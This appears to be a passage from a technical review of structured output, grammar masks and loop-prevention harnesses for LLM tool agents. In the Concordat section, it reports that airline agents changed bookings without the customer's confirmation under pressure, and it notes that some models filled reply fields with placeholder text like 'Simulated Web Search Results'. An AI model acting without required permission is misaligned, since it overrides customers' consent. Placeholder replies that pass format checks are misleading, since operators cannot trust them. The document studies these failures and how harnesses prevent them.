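The newer commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format than in free text. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast either, but enforcing other formats hurt GPT-5.4-nano badly. Its maths accuracy was 2.7 points below free text when XML was only requested and 59.4 points below when XML was enforced. Under enforcement, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solutions.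 Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to write enforced JSON but not enforced XML. The older GPT-5-nano performed well with the same XML grammar.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked four commercial models to solve hard maths problems in JSON, without a mask. The long schema had fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Another prompt asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of longer instructions.

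| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy with JSON in Fan's test but not in Lee and colleagues', mainly because Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. With a much shorter schema that had a single reasoning field, it did at least as well as in free text. GPT-4o-mini's replies were never cut off, so the length limit can't explain its loss.

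Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test, the model's accuracy was 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, because accuracy in the other conditions hardly changed. This is possible, but outsiders can't check it.

The most capable model in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be chance. It solved 94.7% in JSON when it could reason at length before replying. None of these studies covers a frontier model from the second half of 2026, and Fan didn't test masks. The evidence on current frontier models is therefore thin, and it covers only requests for a format, not masks.

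### Reasoning before the answer

A schema that allows only a final answer prevents the model from writing out any working. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this limits which problems it can solve. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential computing steps per token. If the schema allows only "yes" or "no", the model must finish the whole computation within those steps. One problem that is probably out of reach is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of any size. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are different, as most computer scientists believe. If the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, each token of reasoning adds more steps and the limit disappears.

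Fan found that GPT-4o's accuracy on hard maths fell from 56% in free text to 17% when the prompt asked for JSON containing only the answer. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60% to 10% when the API forced it to reply with a tool call, because it wrote the call without any working.

In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema with only an answer field. It answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first writes an unconstrained draft, it gives the right answer, 14. With drafts, one model with a billion parameters went from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K. Reddy and colleagues argue that a draft reduces the distortion from masking, but in this example the draft also lets the model do the algebra, which may matter more.

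An operator can make room for reasoning by adding a reasoning field before the answer. In an earlier paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a single-call method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the engine then applies the schema. In their later tests, the trigger was the token that would normally end the reply. An operator can also make two calls, one to solve the problem in free text and another to convert the solution into JSON.

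Nguyen and colleagues compared all three, with format and validity constraints on each. In the two-call design, Qwen3-32B did the conversion.

| Task and model | Reasoning field | Free reasoning, one call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Letters of eight names, Llama3-8B | 2.4% | 28.7% | 31.9% |
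| Letters of eight names, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Letters of eight names, Qwen3.5-9B | 62.7% | 70.5% | 68.2% |

Free reasoning beat the reasoning field in every row, by a wide margin for the weaker models and a small one for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. But elsewhere, when Qwen3-8B joined the letters of four names, the reasoning field did best, at 79.6%, compared with 76.4% for free reasoning in one call and 73.5% for two calls.

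A reasoning field in JSON may help less than free reasoning because models write less in it. On the four-name task, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens inside JSON and got 9.8% right, compared with 157 tokens and 65.2% when it reasoned freely in one call.

Lee and colleagues also found that two calls recovered most of the lost accuracy. Two calls raised accuracy significantly over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. Letting the model reason privately before a single reply raised accuracy more on average (9.2 points, compared with 6.8 for two calls), but lowered it in 11 combinations. Two calls take longer and use about twice as many tokens.

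Nearly all of these tests use maths or logic puzzles. Choosing between `search` and `open` is closer to classification, where Tam and colleagues often found that JSON helped, so the office agent may gain little from extra reasoning. If its operator still wants reasoning, the agent can't write it as free text before the call, because it must reply only with a JSON object. The operator could add a `reason` field, but it has to come before `tool` in the schema. Otherwise the agent will choose its action before it writes the reason.

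## Restricting which actions an agent can take

The office agent's fixed schema enforces a format, but it still allows the call to open march.pdf after that call has failed. To stop an agent from repeating itself, the harness has to recompute the allowed actions before each step, using the record of the agent's past actions.

### A new set of actions at each step

Let $A$ be the set of calls that the schema allows, and $F_t$ the set of calls that have failed before step $t$. The harness then allows

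$$A_t = A \setminus F_t$$

which means every call in $A$ except those in $F_t$. A mask can enforce this set in the same way as it enforces a schema.

Suppose the office agent has searched for "March invoice" and found nothing. For the next step, the model gives `search` a probability of 0.7, `open` 0.2 and `wait` 0.1, so greedy decoding would pick `search` again. If the harness masks `search`, renormalization divides the other two probabilities by their total of 0.3, which raises `open` to 0.67 and `wait` to 0.33.

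The agent will now try to open a file, although it has no file name. `open` is still twice as likely as `wait`, so the mask has added no information about which is better. By removing the whole search tool, the harness also ruled out a search for different words, which may have been the best next step. Blocking only the search that failed would be better.

Changing the set of allowed tools at every step also makes more work for the engine that computes the masks, because an agent with 20 tools has more than a million possible sets. XGrammar-2, the engine by Li, Dong and colleagues, limits this work by reusing masks for the parts that the sets share. Operators can use the `allowed_tools` setting, described in XGrammar's documentation page *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, to limit a single request to some of the agent's tools without building the set by hand.

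### Blocking the last token of a failed call

Gumaan's ban, which cut exact repeats without raising task success, works on single calls. It has four steps:

1. The harness stores every call that has failed in the run as a sequence of tokens.
2. Before the model picks its next token, the software checks whether the text written so far ends with all but the last token of a stored call.
3. If it does, the software sets the score of that last token to minus infinity.
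4. The model picks the most probable token that remains, and the check repeats until the reply ends.

The ban has to act on the last token because a failed call and the correct one often begin the same way. The office agent's failed call, `{"tool": "open", "file": "march.pdf", "page": 1}`, starts with the same tokens as the call that later opens inv-03.pdf. Blocking the first token would block every valid call, since they all begin with a brace. Blocking `march` would also rule out a file called march-final.pdf.

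However, the ban takes effect only after the model has written nearly the whole call, and the model can't go back. If the office agent's schema is also in force, the agent can only add more digits after `"page": 1`, because the ban has removed the closing brace, so it will request page 10 or 11 of a file that doesn't exist. Gumaan's agent did much the same when it kept a faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. A harness could instead return to the file name and block `march.pdf` there, but it would need a way to identify which part of the call was wrong.

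Exact repeats still occurred in three of Gumaan's 24 runs despite the ban. In each case, the parser had rejected the repeated text, such as a call with an unbalanced parenthesis. The ban compares tokens, whereas Gumaan counted repeats by comparing parsed actions. Because the same visible text can consist of different tokens, Gumaan banned each call both with and without a leading space.

The ban was still useful when the harness had replaced the failed call with a description, although it took effect at about half as many tokens as with the original record. The model could no longer copy the call from its context, but it could still arrive at the same call from the task and the tool descriptions. In Chen and colleagues' deletion tests, Qwen3-8B also often returned to a call after the harness had removed all trace of it.

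### Penalising longer and longer copies

A ban does nothing until the last token and then blocks it completely. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, test a more gradual method called DRY, which several open-source programs for running models already include. At each step, DRY looks for the longest passage at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, and finds the token that came next on the earlier occasion. If the matching passage is $n$ tokens long and $n$ is at least a threshold $L$, DRY subtracts

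$$\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

from that token's score. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$, for example, a match of two tokens costs 0.8, which cuts the token's odds to a little under half. A match of five tokens costs 4.3, and a match of ten costs 70, which amounts to a ban. DRY therefore starts to push the model off a repeated passage early, when it can still write something else.

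Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with other methods on 16,566 texts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens that extended a match |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Random changes, as frequent as DRY's | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
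| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any short sequence | 4.3% |

The three ordinary penalties lower the score of any token that has appeared before, wherever it appeared. DRY cut the repetition rate by 47% and roughly halved it in two larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B. The complete ban on repeated sequences cut the rate further, but on Llama-3-70B-Instruct it lowered accuracy by more than ten points on tests of school maths and general knowledge, while DRY left both scores about the same. DRY delayed the first loop less than the ordinary repetition penalty did. Text ran for an average of 107 tokens before looping with DRY, 137 with the ordinary penalty and 100 with no method.

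These tests used dialogue, stories and formatted text, but no agents. DRY seems poorly suited to tool calls. To protect formatting, it stops matching at certain characters, by default newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. The office agent's calls contain a colon or a quotation mark every few characters, so DRY would hardly detect a repeated call. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY wrongly penalised formatting tokens more than 23 times as often without these exceptions. Removing them would therefore penalise the braces and field names that every call has to contain.

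An agent also has to copy file names and customer numbers exactly from results into its calls, and DRY would penalize copying long ones. Gumaan's ban avoids both problems because it applies only to complete calls that have failed.

### Reworded repeats and useful repeats

A ban on exact text would have missed the office agent's repeat at step 2, because the agent swapped two fields. The harness can catch such repeats by normalising calls before comparing them, or by using a grammar that fixes the order of the fields so that the same call always has the same text. XGrammar keeps the declared order by default and can limit how many spaces the model writes in a row. Format enforcement can therefore make a ban more reliable, although it doesn't prevent repetition. In Gumaan's runs, normalising the calls never turned up an extra repeat.

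A ban can also block a call worth retrying. The table shows what the office agent can still do after its call to open march.pdf fails, depending on what the harness blocks.

| What the harness blocks | Same call, fields swapped | Retry once march.pdf has uploaded | First call to open inv-03.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| The normalised call | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
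| The normalised call, until something changes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The whole `open` tool | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Lifting the ban when something changes works best here, but the harness needs a rule for what counts as a change. A pause, a new message from the user or a call that edits a file could each count. In Chen and colleagues' example of an agent counting servers, repeating the search was pointless until the agent marked the last server as visited, after which the same search could return something new.

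None of these rules would catch a search for "March invoice" followed by one for "invoice for March". A harness could compare calls more loosely, but Chen and colleagues' data suggest this would do harm. They counted several kinds of repetition by Qwen3-8B on CodeGym.

| Kind of call | Share of actions, full history | Share of actions, summarised history | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
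| Same call, same result | 6.6% | 24.8% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.00 |
| Near-repeat | 46.7% | 34.3% | 0.68 |

A near-repeat is a call to the same tool with different arguments, where either the arguments differ only slightly or the result is identical. The odds ratio, measured with the full history, compares tasks with and without such a call, and a value above 1 means that tasks with such a call failed more often. Near-repeats made up almost half of the agent's actions and were more common in tasks it solved. Many were probably ordinary exploration, such as checking one cell of a grid after another, so a rule against them would severely limit the agent.

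Repeats that returned new information were linked to failure even more strongly than pointless ones, so a harness can't use the failure rate to decide which repeats to block. The link doesn't show that these repeats caused the failures, since a hard task may require more checking.

### Refusing a call the model has already written

Chen and colleagues also tested a blocker that doesn't restrict what the model writes. When Qwen3-8B repeats a call it has already made, the harness returns the earlier result with a warning instead of executing the call again. This method can be used with any model, including those whose decoding an operator can't change.

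In the paper's main results, the loop rate is 57.3% without the blocker and 46.7% with it, counting calls that the blocker refused. Among calls that the harness executed, the loop rate fell to 5.7%. The table also shows the effect of DeLoop, the paper's method of training the model on its own loops.

| Setup | Loop rate, executed calls | Tasks where the agent tried to repeat a call | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
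|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 57.3% | 69.8% | 5.29 | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Blocker | 5.7% | 71.3% | 4.77 | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 13.6% | 0.38 | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| DeLoop and blocker | 1.3% | 13.7% | 0.25 | 27.7% | 4.84 |

The blocker and DeLoop have almost the same loop rate, but the agents behave very differently. With the blocker alone, the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as many as before. It also used slightly more tokens per task (24,900, up from 23,900), because the model still writes every refused call in full. Blocking these calls didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

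Refusing a second identical search saves very little, but refusing a second identical payment could save a customer's money, even if the agent keeps trying. The blocker also works alongside training, catching most of the repeats that remain afterward. The blocker's figures come from one run each, so the rise in tasks solved from 25.9% to 27.7% may be due to chance.

### Withholding tools until the customer agrees

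A harness can also keep a tool off the model's list until the agent is allowed to use it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this. For each tool, the programmer specifies the stage of the conversation when it is available and the stage it leads to. A refund agent might start with only a tool for checking the customer's identity. If the check succeeds, the harness replaces that tool with one for proposing a refund, which a person must then approve.

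In this design each call moves the agent to a new stage, so it can't make the same call twice. In a similar design for the office agent, a failed `open` would leave only `search` available until a search succeeded. This would have prevented the repeat at step 2 without comparing any calls, though the agent could still try march.pdf again after searching.

A badly designed set of stages could leave an agent with nothing useful to do. Concordat checks for this in advance and rejects any design that has a stage with no path to an end point. It also lets the programmer cap tokens and tool calls. A cap eventually ends any loop, including loops of reworded calls that a ban would miss.

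Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The agent always had the tools for looking things up, but it had the tools for changing bookings only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". To test the rule under pressure, Sikaroudi had the simulated customers answer the first request for confirmation with a complaint such as "just do it and stop asking", and say yes only if the agent asked again.

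| Model | Tools | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All available | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Withheld until "yes" | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | All available | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Withheld until "yes" | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the harness and the scoring program use the same test for a "yes". That test is crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". The informative results are how often the ordinary agents broke the rule and how much the restriction reduced performance. Of the 49 unconfirmed changes Sikaroudi read, 47 followed a complaint or a message that confirmed nothing. With cooperative customers, neither version of the Haiku agent broke the rule, and each passed 44 of the 50 tasks.

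The restricted Haiku agent completed seven fewer tasks than the unrestricted one, a difference that could be chance. In 13 runs, only the unrestricted agent passed. In 11 of those, it had made the change without permission, while the restricted agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. τ-bench counts such a run as a success if the booking ends up as expected, so part of the difference comes from tasks that the unrestricted agent passed by breaking the rule.

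Sikaroudi then told the agent that a complaint is neither a confirmation nor a reason to hand the customer over. GPT-4.1 had this instruction and lost no tasks overall. But Haiku wasn't tested again with it, so the instruction may not explain GPT-4.1's result.

Withholding a tool seems to change what the model tries to do as well as what it does. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the restricted agent attempted an unconfirmed change once, while the unrestricted agent made such changes in 13 tasks. Qwen3-8B kept trying to repeat calls when the blocker refused them. One likely reason for the difference is that Concordat removes forbidden tools from the list before the model writes, while the blocker refuses calls after the model writes them. The two studies used different models and rules, so confirming this would require testing both methods on the same agent.

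Changing the list of available tools can also cause problems. In Sikaroudi's first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. The system prompt now explains that tools appear step by step, and each result ends with a list of the actions available next.

### Restrictions that remove the right action

The office agent's grammar could itself cause loops, because it allows `open`, `search` and `wait` but doesn't let the agent tell the user that the invoice can't be found. If the invoice doesn't exist, the agent can only keep making calls until it runs out of steps. Any set of allowed actions should therefore include a way to stop or decline.

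A model may still choose a tool when none is suitable, even if "None" is an allowed answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on questions that each came with a list of ten tools. Half of the questions had a suitable tool in the list, and the rest did not. A mask limited the answer to the ten names or "None". Compared with free writing, the mask improved the choice of tool for every model in both English and Korean. But it made correct refusals less common in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and did not make them more common in any.

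Lee also measured the mask's effect separately from that of the rule that stops the answer after one line. For Qwen3-0.6B in English, adding the mask to one-line answers raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Across the study, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of those answers had been unreadable, so it mostly repaired the format and did little to improve when the models declined. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

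A restriction can also stop an agent from using tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a working business agent that stopped searching for information once its operators required a JSON reply. The researchers reproduced the failure with tasks that need outside information, such as checking whether a company is legitimate. They compared three conditions: tools without a schema, tools with a schema for the reply, and a schema without tools.

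| Model | Used a tool, no schema | Used a tool, with schema | Valid reply, schema without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (SGLang) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (vLLM) | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |

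(SGLang and vLLM are programs for running models on a server.)

Each percentage is based on only five rounds. If a single model makes no tool calls in five rounds, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 45%. The same result in all seven open-weight setups is much less likely to be due to chance, and the researchers also found a mechanism that explains it.

Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag whose first character is `<`, but the schema required a JSON object, which has to begin with `{`. The mask enforcing the schema therefore gave `<` a probability of zero at the start of the reply, so the model couldn't begin a normal call, however likely `<` was before masking. Li, Zhang and Lv overstate this when they write that the mask blocks `<` throughout the reply, because text inside a JSON string can contain it.

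The other tests fit this explanation. Neither telling the model to use a tool nor an API setting that requires one made a difference, and a schema with one to three fields did as much harm as one with more than 20. Training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, as one would expect, since training changes the model's scores and the mask then overrides them.

The researchers also suggest that the models may prioritize following the schema over using tools. The mask alone is enough to explain the results, though. Asking for the same schema in the prompt, without the mask, would show whether the models have this preference. The researchers traced the mask only for Qwen's format, so the mask explanation is likely but less certain for GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron.

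The replies would have passed any check that covered only their format. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Some replies set a field called `need_search` to true, although the object left no way to search.

### Letting the model choose between a call and an answer

The simplest fix is to separate calling tools from formatting the reply. Li, Zhang and Lv first let the model call tools with no schema. They then added the results to the context, removed the tools and had the model write its reply under the schema. Tool use rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every reply was still valid. This requires an extra query to the model, which has to read the request and all of the results again.

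Another repair is to drop the reply schema whenever tools are available. In April 2026, the contributor he-yufeng proposed a change to vLLM, *fix*, which describes the same failure and removes the schema when the model can choose between a tool call and an answer. An earlier change already did this for requests that require a tool call, so Li, Zhang and Lv's result for that setting may depend on the software version. The April proposal, still open at the end of May, makes tool calls possible again but no longer guarantees the format of the final answer.

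A better grammar can keep both. The office agent's grammar needs two more rules:

```
reply  → call | answer
answer → {"answer": STRING}
```

The mask now allows two continuations after `{"`. If a model marks its calls with a tag, the grammar must let the reply begin with either `<` or `{`. The model can then take either action, and its own probabilities determine which, so it may still call a tool when it should answer.

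XGrammar's ready-made grammars can partly restrict which actions an agent takes. In the default mode, the model may write text, tool calls or both. Other modes require at least one call, force a particular tool or turn tools off. An operator can also limit each reply to one call, which lets the harness update the allowed actions before the next call. The text around a call is still unconstrained, so an operator who needs a structured final answer has to add a schema for it.

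Commercial services have begun to support the combination directly. Anthropic says developers can use its settings for tool calls and for the final reply in the same request. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* lists structured output with tools as a preview feature for Gemini 3 models only.

Combining tools with structured output may cause repeated actions. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who had turned on both says the model sometimes called the same tool with the same arguments endlessly, even though it received a result each time. The problem was rare and seemed to occur less often with reasoning switched off. The user had set the temperature to zero, so ordinary repetition under greedy decoding could also explain it. Google now offers the combination for some models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

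In *tool_choice*, a post on Hugging Face, another user reports that requiring a tool call made GLM-5.2 hang on vLLM. The user suspects that the grammar blocked a token from the model's reasoning format. Letting the model choose whether to call a tool fixed the problem, and so did naming the one tool it had to call.
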